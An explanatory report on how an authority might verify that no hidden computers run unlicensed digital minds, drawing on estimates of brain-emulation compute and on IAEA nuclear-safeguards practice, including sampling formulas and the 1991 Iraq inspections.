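# Verifying that no hidden computers are running unlicensed digital minds

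## What would have to be verified, and how large one digital mind is

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It could be an emulated human brain or an AI system with interests that matter morally for its own sake. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and philosophers disagree about whether any of today's AI systems has such interests. But software is easy to copy, so a society that came to recognise digital minds might want to limit how many run at once. It could cap the total and issue licences, each allowing the holder to run a stated number of minds on stated computers. Some authority would then have to check that nobody was running unlicensed ones.

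No country has a scheme to check for hidden computers running unlicensed digital minds. How the checks would work can only be inferred from neighbouring fields, such as nuclear safeguards, biological arms control and the policing of illegal computing, where inspectors have long experience of looking for things that their owners prefer to hide. These inferences are only as good as the assumptions they make about digital minds. The most important assumption is how many chips and watts one mind needs, because a mind that ran on a single chip would be much easier to hide than one that filled a warehouse.

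An *instance* is one running copy of a digital mind, and a cap would limit the number of instances. A *stored copy* is the file from which someone can start an instance. The *verifier* is the party that checks compliance, perhaps a national agency or an international inspectorate. The *prover* is the party that has to demonstrate compliance, perhaps a cloud company or a whole state. Computers that the prover has reported to the verifier are *declared hardware*, and all others are *undeclared*.

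Counting instances is harder than the definition suggests. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a forecast from the research group Rethink Priorities, points out that one model on one cluster of chips might act as a hundred different virtual friends. Shiller counts these as a hundred minds rather than one, because the forecast tracks what users meet, not how engineers arrange the hardware. A licensing authority would also need a counting rule, and a lax one would let a prover run many minds on a single licence. Emulated brains are easier to count, since each running emulation has to keep its own separate state in memory.

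### Why limit the number of minds

One case for limits comes from *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a list of claims that Bostrom and Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put forward "very tentatively" and declined to endorse outright. Much of the case rests on how quickly and cheaply digital minds can be copied. Raising a human takes nearly two decades, whereas another instance of a digital mind can be started with a file and an available computer.

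That difference creates problems for institutions that depend on slow reproduction. If a party can mass-produce minds that reliably support its cause, and each mind has one vote, the party can manufacture a majority. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Welfare provision has the same problem. A universal basic income can be sustained for a long while if the population grows by a percent or so a year, but not if it doubles in an afternoon, so the need to regulate reproduction arrives in the short run instead of the very long run. Bostrom and Shulman also want rules against creating minds that would lack adequately good lives, because a firm or state that creates minds for profit may not care about them as human parents mostly care about their children. They do not consider the minds' consent sufficient, since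 one unusually compliant individual, copied often enough to meet demand, could become an enormous exploited underclass whose every member had agreed to the work.

An owner could also create, imprison, torment, copy or kill a digital mind entirely inside a private machine, and neighbours would see and hear nothing. Bostrom and Shulman compare the protection such minds would need to the services that guard against child abuse. They conclude that society must be able to govern every machine that could run a digital mind, which means monitoring privately owned computers too.

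These arguments call for different kinds of checking. An undeclared mind cannot vote or draw a basic income, because both require credentials. A government that worried only about elections and budgets could therefore check identities at polling stations and payment offices without inspecting private computers. The main exception is an owner who builds up a hidden population and later reveals it, demanding recognition for all its members at once. Bostrom and Shulman suggest reducing that incentive by limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, a legal remedy that requires no search. If the aim is to prevent abuse, however, someone has to search for hidden minds, because officials would not otherwise encounter the victims. Secrecy is also part of the harm in these cases, and even one missed instance matters.

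The propositions include neither a cap nor a licence. Bostrom and Shulman want reproduction regulated in some form, but they thought it premature to call for government regulation when so little was known. A society could take their concerns seriously and set welfare standards without limiting numbers. It would still have to find minds whose owners had not declared them, so most of the verification problem remains even without a cap.

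An obvious objection is that a state able to look inside every computer would have a powerful tool for repression. Bostrom and Shulman list more durable despotism among the dangers of AI-assisted coordination. They hope that inspectors who forget what they saw could protect legitimate privacy, but they concede that wider use of cryptography may make some things easier to hide. How intrusive the checks would have to be depends first on the technical question of what a hidden mind looks like from outside.

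### Where extra instances could run

The simplest way to cheat is to use undeclared hardware. Someone could buy accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI computations, through a front company and install them in an unmarked building that the verifier doesn't know to inspect.

Unlicensed digital minds could also run on the unused capacity of declared hardware. Suppose a data centre is licensed for 1,000 instances but has enough machines for 1,100. The verifier can visit and count the racks, but cannot tell by looking whether a given rack is running a weather model or a digital mind. The operator can describe the extra capacity as spares, maintenance or ordinary business.

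Stored copies break no cap while they stay on a disk. They draw no power and give off no heat, so they leave no signature, or physical trace that an outsider could notice. But they remove most of the delay between deciding to cheat and cheating, because an owner who has a stored copy needs only a free computer to run it.

To run an unlicensed digital mind, a violator needs both a stored copy of the mind and a computer capable of running it. If a verifier could account for all the capable computers in the world and everything they ran, it could ignore the stored copies. Nobody is likely to manage that completely, and every gap in the control of hardware makes the stored copies matter more.

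### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Checking a declaration involves verifying separately that it is correct and that it is complete. It is correct if the listed items are where the prover says they are and are doing what the prover says, and complete if the list leaves nothing out.

Inspectors can check whether a declaration is correct by sampling the servers it lists. Suppose a declared data centre has 10,000 servers, 1% of which are running unlicensed instances, and an inspector has a reliable test for a single server. If the inspector tests 300 servers at random, the chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Testing 3% of the servers is enough because the inspector has a list from which to draw the sample. An undeclared warehouse across town is not on that list, so even testing all 10,000 servers would reveal nothing about it.

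Completeness therefore calls for a search of places that nobody has declared, and the value of an empty-handed search depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a hidden facility exists, and *d* the detection probability, the chance that the search finds such a facility if it is there. Leaving false alarms aside, the probability that one exists after the search has found nothing is

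p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If a verifier begins with a 20% suspicion that a hidden digital mind exists, a search that finds nothing lowers it to about 2.4% if the search had a 90% chance of detecting such a mind, but only to about 18% if it had a 10% chance. The suspicion never reaches zero unless *d*, the probability of detection, is exactly 1. In practice, *d* depends on how much the hidden mind stands out from its surroundings, which almost everywhere include computers doing lawful work. The verifier therefore has to know roughly how many chips and how much electricity one mind needs.

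### The low-estimate mind

The human brain is a natural starting point for estimating the size of a digital mind. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways to estimate the computing power needed to match it in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy. Computing power is measured here in floating-point operations per second, where a floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.

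Carlsmith gives most weight to estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do. These range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Another method starts with a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. A third derives an upper limit from the brain's energy use, since physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed, but asks readers to treat these numbers as tentative.

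One can convert operations into a number of chips by using the H100, an accelerator from the American company Nvidia, as the unit. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most recent survey of the field, gives the theoretical capacity of a cluster of 100,000 H100s built by the AI company xAI as over 100 exaFLOPS, or 10^20 operations a second, at 16-bit precision. That is about 10^15 operations a second for each chip, which happens to match Carlsmith's middle figure.

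The *low-estimate mind* is therefore one that needs 10^15 operations a second (one H100-equivalent) and 1 kW of electricity. The 1 kW is a round-number assumption that covers the chip and its share of the server and cooling.

Carlsmith estimates how much computing would be enough to perform the tasks a brain performs, given the right software. A system could do this without reproducing any person's brain, so the low-estimate mind fits an efficient AI system better than an emulated person. Carlsmith also assumes that memory and communication between chips are adequate, which is a large assumption for emulations.

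### The high-estimate mind

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, considered what computing resources an emulation would need at eleven levels of detail, from whole brain regions to quantum states. They define an emulation as reproducing the internal causal workings of a brain, while a simulation reproduces only its outward results. Nobody knows which level is detailed enough, and the processing required depends heavily on the answer. They estimate 10^15 operations a second if groups of neurons can stand in for individual ones, 10^18 if the model must follow every neuron's spikes, 10^22 if it must follow the electrical state of each small compartment of each neuron, and 10^43 if it must follow single molecules.

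The *high-estimate mind* is based on the spiking level. It has 10^14 synapses (the connections between neurons), each updated a thousand times a second at ten operations per update. That comes to 10^18 operations a second, which requires 1,000 H100-equivalents and 1 MW. Sandberg and Bostrom give the same total, but their own factors, which include 10^15 synapses, multiply to 10^19.

However, memory may determine the number of chips more than arithmetic does. A running emulation has to keep the strength of every synapse in fast memory. At one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, that takes 100 terabytes (TB). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the synapses alone fill about 1,250 chips. This is close to the 1,000 chips of the high-estimate mind, and the agreement between two different calculations is somewhat reassuring, but one byte per synapse is a low figure. Sandberg and Bostrom budget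 eight bytes for each connection at the spiking level. The table converts their figures for three levels into H100s, once by arithmetic and once by memory.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | H100s for the arithmetic | Memory | H100s for the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 1 | 50 TB | 625 |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10^18 | 1,000 | 8,000 TB | 100,000 |
| Compartments of neurons | 10^22 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 TB | 125,000 |

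Memory is a tighter constraint than arithmetic by a factor of a hundred or more in the two coarser models, but arithmetic is the tighter constraint in the most detailed one.

The low-estimate mind would run on a single H100, which has room for only one byte per 1,250 synapses. Unless somebody finds an extraordinary method of compression, a mind on one chip cannot be a synapse-by-synapse emulation with its state in fast memory. It would have to be an AI system with a different design.

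Real machines show the importance of memory. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The model is too large to run on fewer than 4,608 of the machine's nodes, which together hold about 2,650 TB of memory. On 18,432 nodes it sustained 24 petaFLOPS (2.4 × 10^16 operations a second), roughly a ninetieth of the processors' theoretical peak, so most of their arithmetic capacity went unused.

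No one has reason to think that LineShine housed a mind. Feng and colleagues set the density of connections from brain scans and drew the individual synapses at random. The synapses never change, so the model cannot learn. Because a formula generated the synapses, the program could regenerate them when needed instead of storing them, which in one test cut memory use to about 22% of the baseline. An emulation of a real person could not save memory this way, because its synapses would have to hold what the person has learned, and no short formula will reproduce them.

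Hardware trends support the same conclusion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the links between chips. Software can reduce the arithmetic by a couple of orders of magnitude by updating a synapse only when a signal arrives, but the synapse must still be stored in memory between signals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a moderately detailed human emulation to need a cluster close in capability to xAI's 100,000 H100s. That is a hundred times the size of the high-estimate mind, and their model leaves out the long-term changes in synapses that let a brain form new memories.

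### What the two sizes can bear

The true requirement could fall outside the low and high estimates. The high estimate is a round number in the lower part of a very wide range, and Carlsmith's plausible range extends a hundredfold below the low estimate. Zanichelli and colleagues call the requirements "radically uncertain" and note that the published estimates of 2008 spanned fifteen orders of magnitude. Nobody can narrow the range by measurement until somebody emulates a brain. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute with a scientist among the survey's contributors, described human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away". AI systems with morally relevant interests could arrive much sooner, and they need not resemble brains in size or any other respect.

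xAI's cluster could run 100,000 minds on the low estimate of a mind's size, or 100 on the high estimate. If a verifier missed 1% of the cluster's chips, those chips could run 1,000 hidden minds on the low estimate, or one on the high estimate. Small minds are the greater concern, because a system that can detect one extra kilowatt would also detect a megawatt, but a system built to detect megawatts could miss hundreds of low-estimate minds in every building.

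Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so an instance running at ten times human speed lives through ten years in one. A cap on the number of minds doesn't account for this, but measurements of computing power would detect it, because running ten times faster takes about ten times as many operations per second. Running minds slowly favours the violator. An owner could keep the synapses in cheap, ordinary memory and run each mind at a hundredth of human speed, which would draw far less power per mind while still exceeding the cap.

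### How many minds to expect

The size of the licensed population also matters, because unlicensed minds are easier to hide when there are many licensed ones. Shiller estimates it in two ways. First, he lists possible uses for digital minds, such as companions, assistants, game characters and replacement workers, and guesses how widely each will spread. Second, he projects the world's stock of AI chips and estimates what share might run minds. The results suggest there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, most of them on servers and only a small portion in robots. Shiller expects demand to limit the number more than computing power does, and puts the uncertainty at several orders of magnitude.

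The forecast covers systems that appear to be candidates for moral concern. Shiller's criteria are consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the ability to learn and general intelligence, and a system can qualify by meeting only some of them. The number of minds with interests that actually matter could therefore be far smaller. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the working sizes, because 100 million low-estimate minds running day and night would draw 100 GW. Populations that large are more plausible if most of the minds are smaller than the low estimate, or if they share chips and are idle for much of the day.

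Even a heavily discounted version would make a verifier's work difficult. If 100 million minds were licensed, 100,000 unlicensed ones would add 0.1% to the total. An authority that relied on comparing totals would notice them only if its counting errors were well below 0.1%.

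## How nuclear inspectors set detection goals, and what the same goals would be for minds

Anyone designing a search for unlicensed minds must first decide how small a violation the search must catch, and how soon. Nuclear inspectors have had to answer both questions with numbers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. The model agreement for these checks, from the early 1970s, gives the objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", where diversion means taking material out of its declared peaceful use. The agreement did not define "timely" or "significant".

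### Turning a treaty phrase into numbers

An advisory group of safeguards experts proposed figures in 1977. The physicist Thomas Cochran, a long-standing critic of the figures, writes in a conference paper (Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*) that the group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and that the IAEA accepted them as such. In an early-1980s account of its safeguards, the IAEA concedes that nobody could deduce the figures from technical principles alone, because the choice also involved policy.

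The *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material with which a country might be able to make one nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). Both figures allow for metal lost in manufacture.

*Conversion time* is how long a violator needs to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates assume the violator has already built the workshops, tested the processes on substitute metals and assembled the non-nuclear parts. The IAEA aimed to detect a diversion within one to three times the conversion time. The resulting timeliness goals appear in the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, published as IAEA (2002).

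| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal in the 2001 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The remaining two figures are probabilities. Inspectors measure only a sample of the material, with imperfect instruments, so they can miss a real diversion or report one that never happened. In the early 1980s the IAEA aimed for a detection probability of 90–95% and a false-alarm probability below 5%. These goals conflict, because an inspector who treats every small discrepancy as suspicious will catch more diversions but also accuse more innocent operators.

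The current glossary, IAEA (2022), keeps most of this, including the same significant quantities and conversion times. It lists detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90% as the common levels for sampling, and gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm probability. The chapter that in 2001 defined the timeliness goals of one month, three months and one year no longer has an entry for them, although a later entry on inspection frequency still mentions timeliness goals. Inspectors now work from a plan written for each country, with its own performance targets, and rely less on one set of rules for every plant of a given type.

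### What the critics dispute

The significant quantities are probably too large. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995), a report for the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, argued for cutting them about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kg of plutonium and exploded with the force of 20,000 tonnes of TNT. Cochran and Paine estimated that the same design with 3 kg would still have yielded about 1,000 tonnes, and that a more sophisticated design could reach that yield with 1 kg.

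The IAEA largely did not contest the physics. Its spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994 that the agency had known for some time that the estimates were too high, but that its member states set the benchmarks. He thought lower benchmarks could easily double the $68 million a year the agency was spending on inspections. A deputy director general replied to Cochran and Paine that repeated reviews had weighed the mass and isotopic make-up of the material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had found too little reason to change the values. He added that detection is a continuum and "not a step function", because inspectors have some chance of noticing any loss and a greater chance of noticing a larger one.

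That reply is right that a significant quantity is a planning value and that nobody is permitted to divert 7.9 kg. But the planning value determines how much inspection a plant receives, so setting it too high lowers the chance of catching a small diversion. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, and that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same.

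A worse problem is that the timeliness goals would let a country finish its bomb parts three weeks before inspectors were due to notice the missing metal. Cochran accepts the conversion time of 7–10 days for metal, since by his reckoning Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, but he finds it puzzling that the goal for detecting the metal's loss is a month. Even a ten-day goal would leave too little time for the IAEA to report to its board, let alone for diplomats to act. He concludes that countries without nuclear weapons should not be allowed a significant quantity of such metal at all, because no inspection schedule can give timely warning.

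Sokolski still makes the same complaint in *IAEA Inspections and Safeguards*, a presentation given after the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites. He also wants the IAEA to accept a false alarm rate above 5% so that it misses fewer diversions, even if that means asking more awkward questions.

Formally meeting a goal is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong. In *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, Roberts (2012) looked at the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity. The IAEA appeared to have formally met its timeliness goals in all four, but had detected the violation only in North Korea. Roberts also reports that the agency rarely met the goals across all its facilities. According to a critique published by the Washington think tank FDD (2017), the IAEA's annual safeguards report no longer includes how often inspectors attain their goals,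 so outsiders can no longer follow this closely.

### One mind, or a quarter of a million

No authority has set a significant quantity for digital minds, and different reasons for a cap imply very different quantities. The following is inference based on the low-estimate mind (one H100-equivalent and 1 kW) and the high-estimate mind (1,000 H100-equivalents and 1 MW).

If the cap exists to protect the minds themselves, the significant quantity is one, because secretly tormenting a single instance is a complete violation, just as kidnapping a single child is. Plutonium is different because someone with half the material needed for a bomb cannot build one.

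If the cap exists to protect elections, one hidden mind hardly matters. If 50 million people vote and the margin is half a percentage point, an owner would need about 250,000 additional voters to overturn the result. The owner would have to build up that many minds in secret before revealing them and demanding recognition. On the low estimate, running them takes 250,000 H100-equivalents and 250 MW. On the high estimate, it takes 250 GW, which nobody could hide.

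Considering wages gives a threshold of similar size. Hidden minds can compete for work without credentials if the firm that owns them sells their work as its own. Suppose a government wants to detect hidden labour once it reaches 1% of a workforce of 100 million people, or one million full-time workers. A mind that works all 168 hours of the week works as many hours as 4.2 people with 40-hour weeks, so about 240,000 minds running at human speed would reach that threshold. This assumes that a mind is as productive per hour as a person and never needs rest.

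*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce international agreements on AI, puts the practical limit of a search between these thresholds. According to the study, hidden facilities without active concealment are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and detection becomes much harder below that. A single building with 250,000 low-estimate minds would use 25 times that much computing power. One high-estimate mind would use a tenth of it, and one low-estimate mind would use a ten-thousandth.

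An owner could, however, split the 250,000 minds among 50 buildings, with 5,000 in each. Nuclear inspectors call this tactic partitioning, in which a country takes less than a significant quantity of material from each of many plants. In an early account, the IAEA treated it as far-fetched because many plants and their staff would have to cooperate, and the country would still have to bring the material together. Minds don't have to be brought together because each one is complete where it runs, so an owner who splits them up faces little more than extra rent and the risk that some staff might talk. Verifiers should therefore expect partitioning as a normal way to cheat.

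A treaty on AI development can ignore small clusters if the danger comes from very large computations. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, requires owners to declare their chips only when a cluster exceeds a set size. A cap that protects minds could safely exempt only clusters with too little computing power to run the smallest mind, and nobody knows how much that mind would need.

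The authority would do better to keep the legal limit separate from the planning value. It could make running even one unlicensed mind an offence and still publish its actual chances of detecting one, a thousand or a hundred thousand. The planning value could also be stricter where checking is easy. At research reactors, IAEA inspectors count fuel assemblies and aim to notice if a single one is missing, even though an assembly normally contains no more than 400 g of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors might similarly be able to count licensed instances on declared hardware down to a single mind, while the planning value for searches elsewhere stayed in the thousands.

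### Counting experience instead of minds

If subjective time is proportional to computing speed, as Bostrom and Shulman hold, there is a simple measure of the harm in a violation:

harm = instances × speed × time,

where speed is relative to a human brain. The result is an amount of subjective time.

If an owner runs one mind at 100 times human speed for one week, the harm is 1 × 100 × 1 week, or 100 weeks, because the mind lives through almost two years in that time. A register of instances would record one unlicensed mind for seven days, the same as for a mind run at ordinary speed. With monthly inspections, the mind could live through more than eight years between two visits.

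The mind's electricity use is a better measure of how much subjective time it has run. If computing power and electricity rise in proportion to speed, a low-estimate mind at 100 times human speed occupies 100 H100-equivalents and draws 100 kW. Over the week it uses 16,800 kWh, the same as it would use in 100 weeks at normal speed. Under these assumptions, a subjective year of a low-estimate mind takes about 8,800 kWh at any speed, and a subjective year of a high-estimate mind takes a thousand times as much. Some minds may be impossible to speed up this much because the links between chips are too slow.

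The same is true of labour. The 240,000 minds in the wage example could be replaced by 2,400 minds running 100 times faster, with the same output and electricity bill. A cap meant to protect wages would therefore work better as a limit on computing than on the number of minds.

The formula gives a happy year and a tormented year the same weight, so an authority concerned with the minds' suffering would have to multiply by some measure of how bad the experience is. It also misses harms that happen once per mind. If an owner starts 1,000 copies and deletes each after a minute at human speed, the total is only about 17 hours of experience, even though 1,000 minds have been deleted. Anyone who thinks that deleting a mind wrongs it also needs to count the instances.

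### Minutes from a stored copy to a mind

The nuclear estimates of conversion time assume a violator who has everything ready. For digital minds, the equivalent is an owner with a stored copy, tested software and an idle computer, who only has to load the file into memory. An H100 chip's memory holds 80 gigabytes, and a drive that reads 5 gigabytes a second would fill it in 16 seconds. A mind of 100 terabytes spread over 1,250 chips could load as quickly if each chip had its own drive. From a shared store delivering 100 gigabytes a second, it would take about 17 minutes. These reading speeds are assumptions, but with slower ones loading would still take only hours.

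Conversion takes much longer for an owner who has the file but no computers, because buying and installing accelerators can take months. Such an owner is like a country with low-enriched uranium, still several slow steps from a weapon. But millions of suitable accelerators already exist for ordinary work, and an owner can switch one from running a weather model to running a mind in the time it takes to stop one program and start another.

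No inspectorate can visit every computer every few minutes, so a verifier of minds would depend almost entirely on continuous monitoring. The IAEA faced a milder version of this problem with plutonium. A full inventory of a processing plant requires stopping production and cleaning out the equipment, which often takes longer than the 7–10 days in which a country could make bomb parts. Between inventories, the IAEA therefore uses seals, cameras, frequent partial counts and, at some larger plants, inspectors who are always present.

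Monitoring for minds would also have to be much more reliable. Sokolski cites a 2005 internal IAEA audit that found cameras had stopped working for more than 30 hours on 12 occasions over six years. The agency learned of these failures only when inspectors collected the recordings, which they did every 90 days. A 30-hour gap may not matter much for spent fuel, which has a conversion time of one to three months, but a mind running at 100 times human speed would live through 125 days in that gap.

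Monitoring could be local, with each chip keeping a record for an inspector to read later. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) develops this idea for rules on training large AI models. Built-in software on each accelerator would save a fingerprint of the chip's memory at random moments, and the owner would have to show which declared computation had produced it. In the paper's worked example, each chip saves one fingerprint every ten days on average. At that rate, a chip that ran a hidden mind for a week would have about a 50% chance of recording it. To have a 90% chance of recording a one-hour run, the chip would need to save a fingerprint about every 26 minutes on average.

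The scheme would need changing before it could find minds, because it relies on how a model's contents change during training. The verifier would also need some way to recognise a mind from its fingerprint. The paper finds no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training an AI model or doing unrelated work such as climate modelling. And a verifier who reads a record a month later can prove that a violation occurred but is too late to prevent it.

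Late detection is more useful for minds than for bombs. Once a country has a bomb, inspectors have failed at their main task, but a hidden mind's suffering builds up over time, and discovery at any point can end it. An authority could therefore base its timeliness goal on how much subjective experience it is prepared to miss. If the limit is one subjective month, it has 30 days to find a mind running at human speed and about seven hours to find one running 100 times faster.

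Lawmakers could lengthen the conversion time for votes by imposing a waiting period, though this would not delay when a mind begins to suffer. If a newly recognised mind had to wait ten years before voting, a hidden population would be of little use at the next election, and annual checks might be enough to protect elections.

Cochran proposed banning countries from holding metal that can be converted into a weapon too quickly. The equivalent for digital minds would be a ban on unlicensed stored copies, but a file is far easier to hide than 8 kg of plutonium, so inspectors would mostly have to check computers.

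### How many machines inspectors would have to test

The IAEA's glossary gives a formula for the number of items an inspector should select at random:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up.

Here N is the number of items, D is the number in violation, and β is the acceptable chance of missing every violation. For a detection probability of 90%, β is 0.1. The formula assumes that the inspector always recognises a violation when testing an item.

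If a country has 100 million homes, each with one computer powerful enough for a low-estimate mind, and exactly one of those computers is running an unlicensed mind, then D = 1 and the formula reduces to n = N(1 − β). Inspectors who sample homes at random must test 90% of them, or 90 million, to have a 90% chance of finding the unlicensed mind.

Suppose the same number of computers is spread across 1,000 large sites, with 100,000 at each, and one site is running unlicensed minds on 1,000 of them. This imaginary industry is larger than the real one was in 2023. Each of its sites would draw 100 MW, whereas *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 MW. With N = 100 million and D = 1,000, the formula gives about 230,000 tests, or 230 at each site.

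| | One machine in one of 100 million homes | 1,000 machines in one of 1,000 large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden low-estimate minds | 1 | 1,000 |
| Tests for a 90% chance of detection | 90 million | 230,000 |
| Places to visit | 90 million | 1,000 |
| False alarms, if 1% of lawful machines trigger one | 900,000 | 2,300 |

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, checking the large sites annually would take 230 inspectors, and the IAEA had about 280 in 2021. Checking the homes would take 90,000 inspectors, and probably more, since travelling between houses takes longer than walking between racks. The home checks would also produce 900,000 false alarms for at most one real discovery, and every false alarm would mean a further search of an innocent person's home.

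The number of inspections needed grows quickly as the target gets smaller. By the paper's figures, inspectors would need 2.43 million chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run that occupied about 10 H100s for a year among 10 million chips. Ten digital minds, at the low estimate of the hardware each needs, would occupy the same hardware and be about as hard to find, even with a complete list of chips to sample from.

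All these numbers hold only if the evidence is still there when the inspector arrives. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a plant usually gets at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection, and a week for less sensitive material. A plant cannot easily replace missing plutonium in a day, but the owner of a hidden mind can shut it down in seconds, keep the stored copy and restart it after the visit. Random testing therefore works only if inspectors give almost no notice or the machine keeps a record that its owner cannot erase.

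The formula also gives the chance of finding at least one violation. Finding one is a sensible aim for the IAEA, because one government is responsible for all the material in a country, and a single proven diversion puts that government in breach. The same applies to a company with 1,000 hidden minds at one site. But suppose 1,000 separate owners each keep one mind at home, among the 100 million. Testing 230,000 homes would again give a 90% chance of finding at least one mind. On average the inspectors would find two or three, and the other owners, who are unconnected to those caught, would carry on.

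## Iraq in 1991 and 2003: what inspections can and cannot show about absence

Random tests can reach only the machines on a list. In the 1980s the IAEA had a list of Iraq's nuclear material, and when its inspectors checked, the material was where Iraq had said it was. Iraq's declaration was correct but incomplete, because it omitted a secret programme to enrich uranium, which meant raising the share of uranium-235 until the uranium was suitable for a bomb. Some of this work went on at a site that the inspectors visited regularly.

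### Beside the inspected buildings

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. According to the IAEA's glossary, the treaty's safeguards cover all nuclear material in all of a country's peaceful activities. But inspectors had routine access only to agreed points inside facilities that the country had declared. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but before 1991 it had never used that power to enter an undeclared site.

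The main site was Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. PNNL, an American national laboratory, has published the recollections of someone who helped prepare the 1991 inspections. In this account, inspectors before the Gulf War visited only two or three facilities at Tuwaitha, under heavy escort. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high surrounded the site to protect it from air attack, and the inspectors did not know what was happening behind them.

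After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear programme and let inspectors go wherever they wished. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq's declaration of 27 April 1991 listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a plant that made uranium concentrate. It left out the enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Sharqat and the places where Iraq was developing the bomb itself. According to an early inspection report to the United Nations, the inspectors aimed to check whether what Iraq had declared was correct and complete, which meant visiting sites Iraq had not mentioned.

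According to an article in the IAEA's bulletin, the press had speculated for years about secret nuclear work, but inspectors had no hard information and only a few leads, which national governments supplied in sanitised form. Those leads pointed to centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. But Iraq had put much of its effort into an older method, in which large magnets bend a beam of uranium so that the lighter atoms follow a tighter curve. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and then largely abandoned it as wasteful, so few people were looking for it.

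Iraqi engineers took the machines apart and moved them from place to place. In June 1991, inspectors following up American satellite images reached a military base as trucks loaded with their magnets were driving away. The inspectors photographed the trucks while guards fired over their heads, and Iraq admitted to the programme about a week later. In September another team found documents on the weapons work. A caption in the IAEA's *Photo Gallery 3, Inspection Findings 1991-1998* records that Iraq held the team in a car park for three days because the inspectors would not hand the documents back.

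A licensed data centre could provide similar cover. If inspectors may enter only three halls, the owner can run hidden minds in a fourth, using the same staff and deliveries. Tarmiya's power came through a buried cable from a 150 MW substation several kilometres away, so the plant lacked the electrical equipment that an analyst would look for. The same arrangement would suit hidden computers well. If each mind used 1 kW, the low estimate, 150 MW would run 150,000 of them. The comparison assumes that data centre inspectors would have rights as narrow as the IAEA once had in Iraq, and lawmakers could give them wider ones.

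### The reforms of the 1990s

The IAEA now checks whether a country's declarations are complete as well as correct, so that it can offer some assurance that the country has no undeclared material or activity.

In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, named for its start date and its aim of producing proposals within two years. Some changes needed no new legal powers, and the IAEA had already made one of them in 1992, when it revised its rule on new plants. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), an IAEA report on Iran, quotes the original rule, which normally required a country to supply a plant's design no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A country could therefore lawfully build almost the entire plant before telling the IAEA. The revised rule requires the design information as soon as the country decides to build.

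Other changes needed each country's consent. The IAEA's board approved a model agreement for them, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. A country that adopts it must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts, and must describe every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can ask to enter those buildings and other locations to resolve a question, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site.

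Inspectors can also take environmental samples, which proved revealing in Iraq. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in single particles of dust. Enrichment plants shed uranium particles, and cleaning rarely removes them all, so a few specks of highly enriched uranium can contradict a declaration that a plant makes only reactor fuel.

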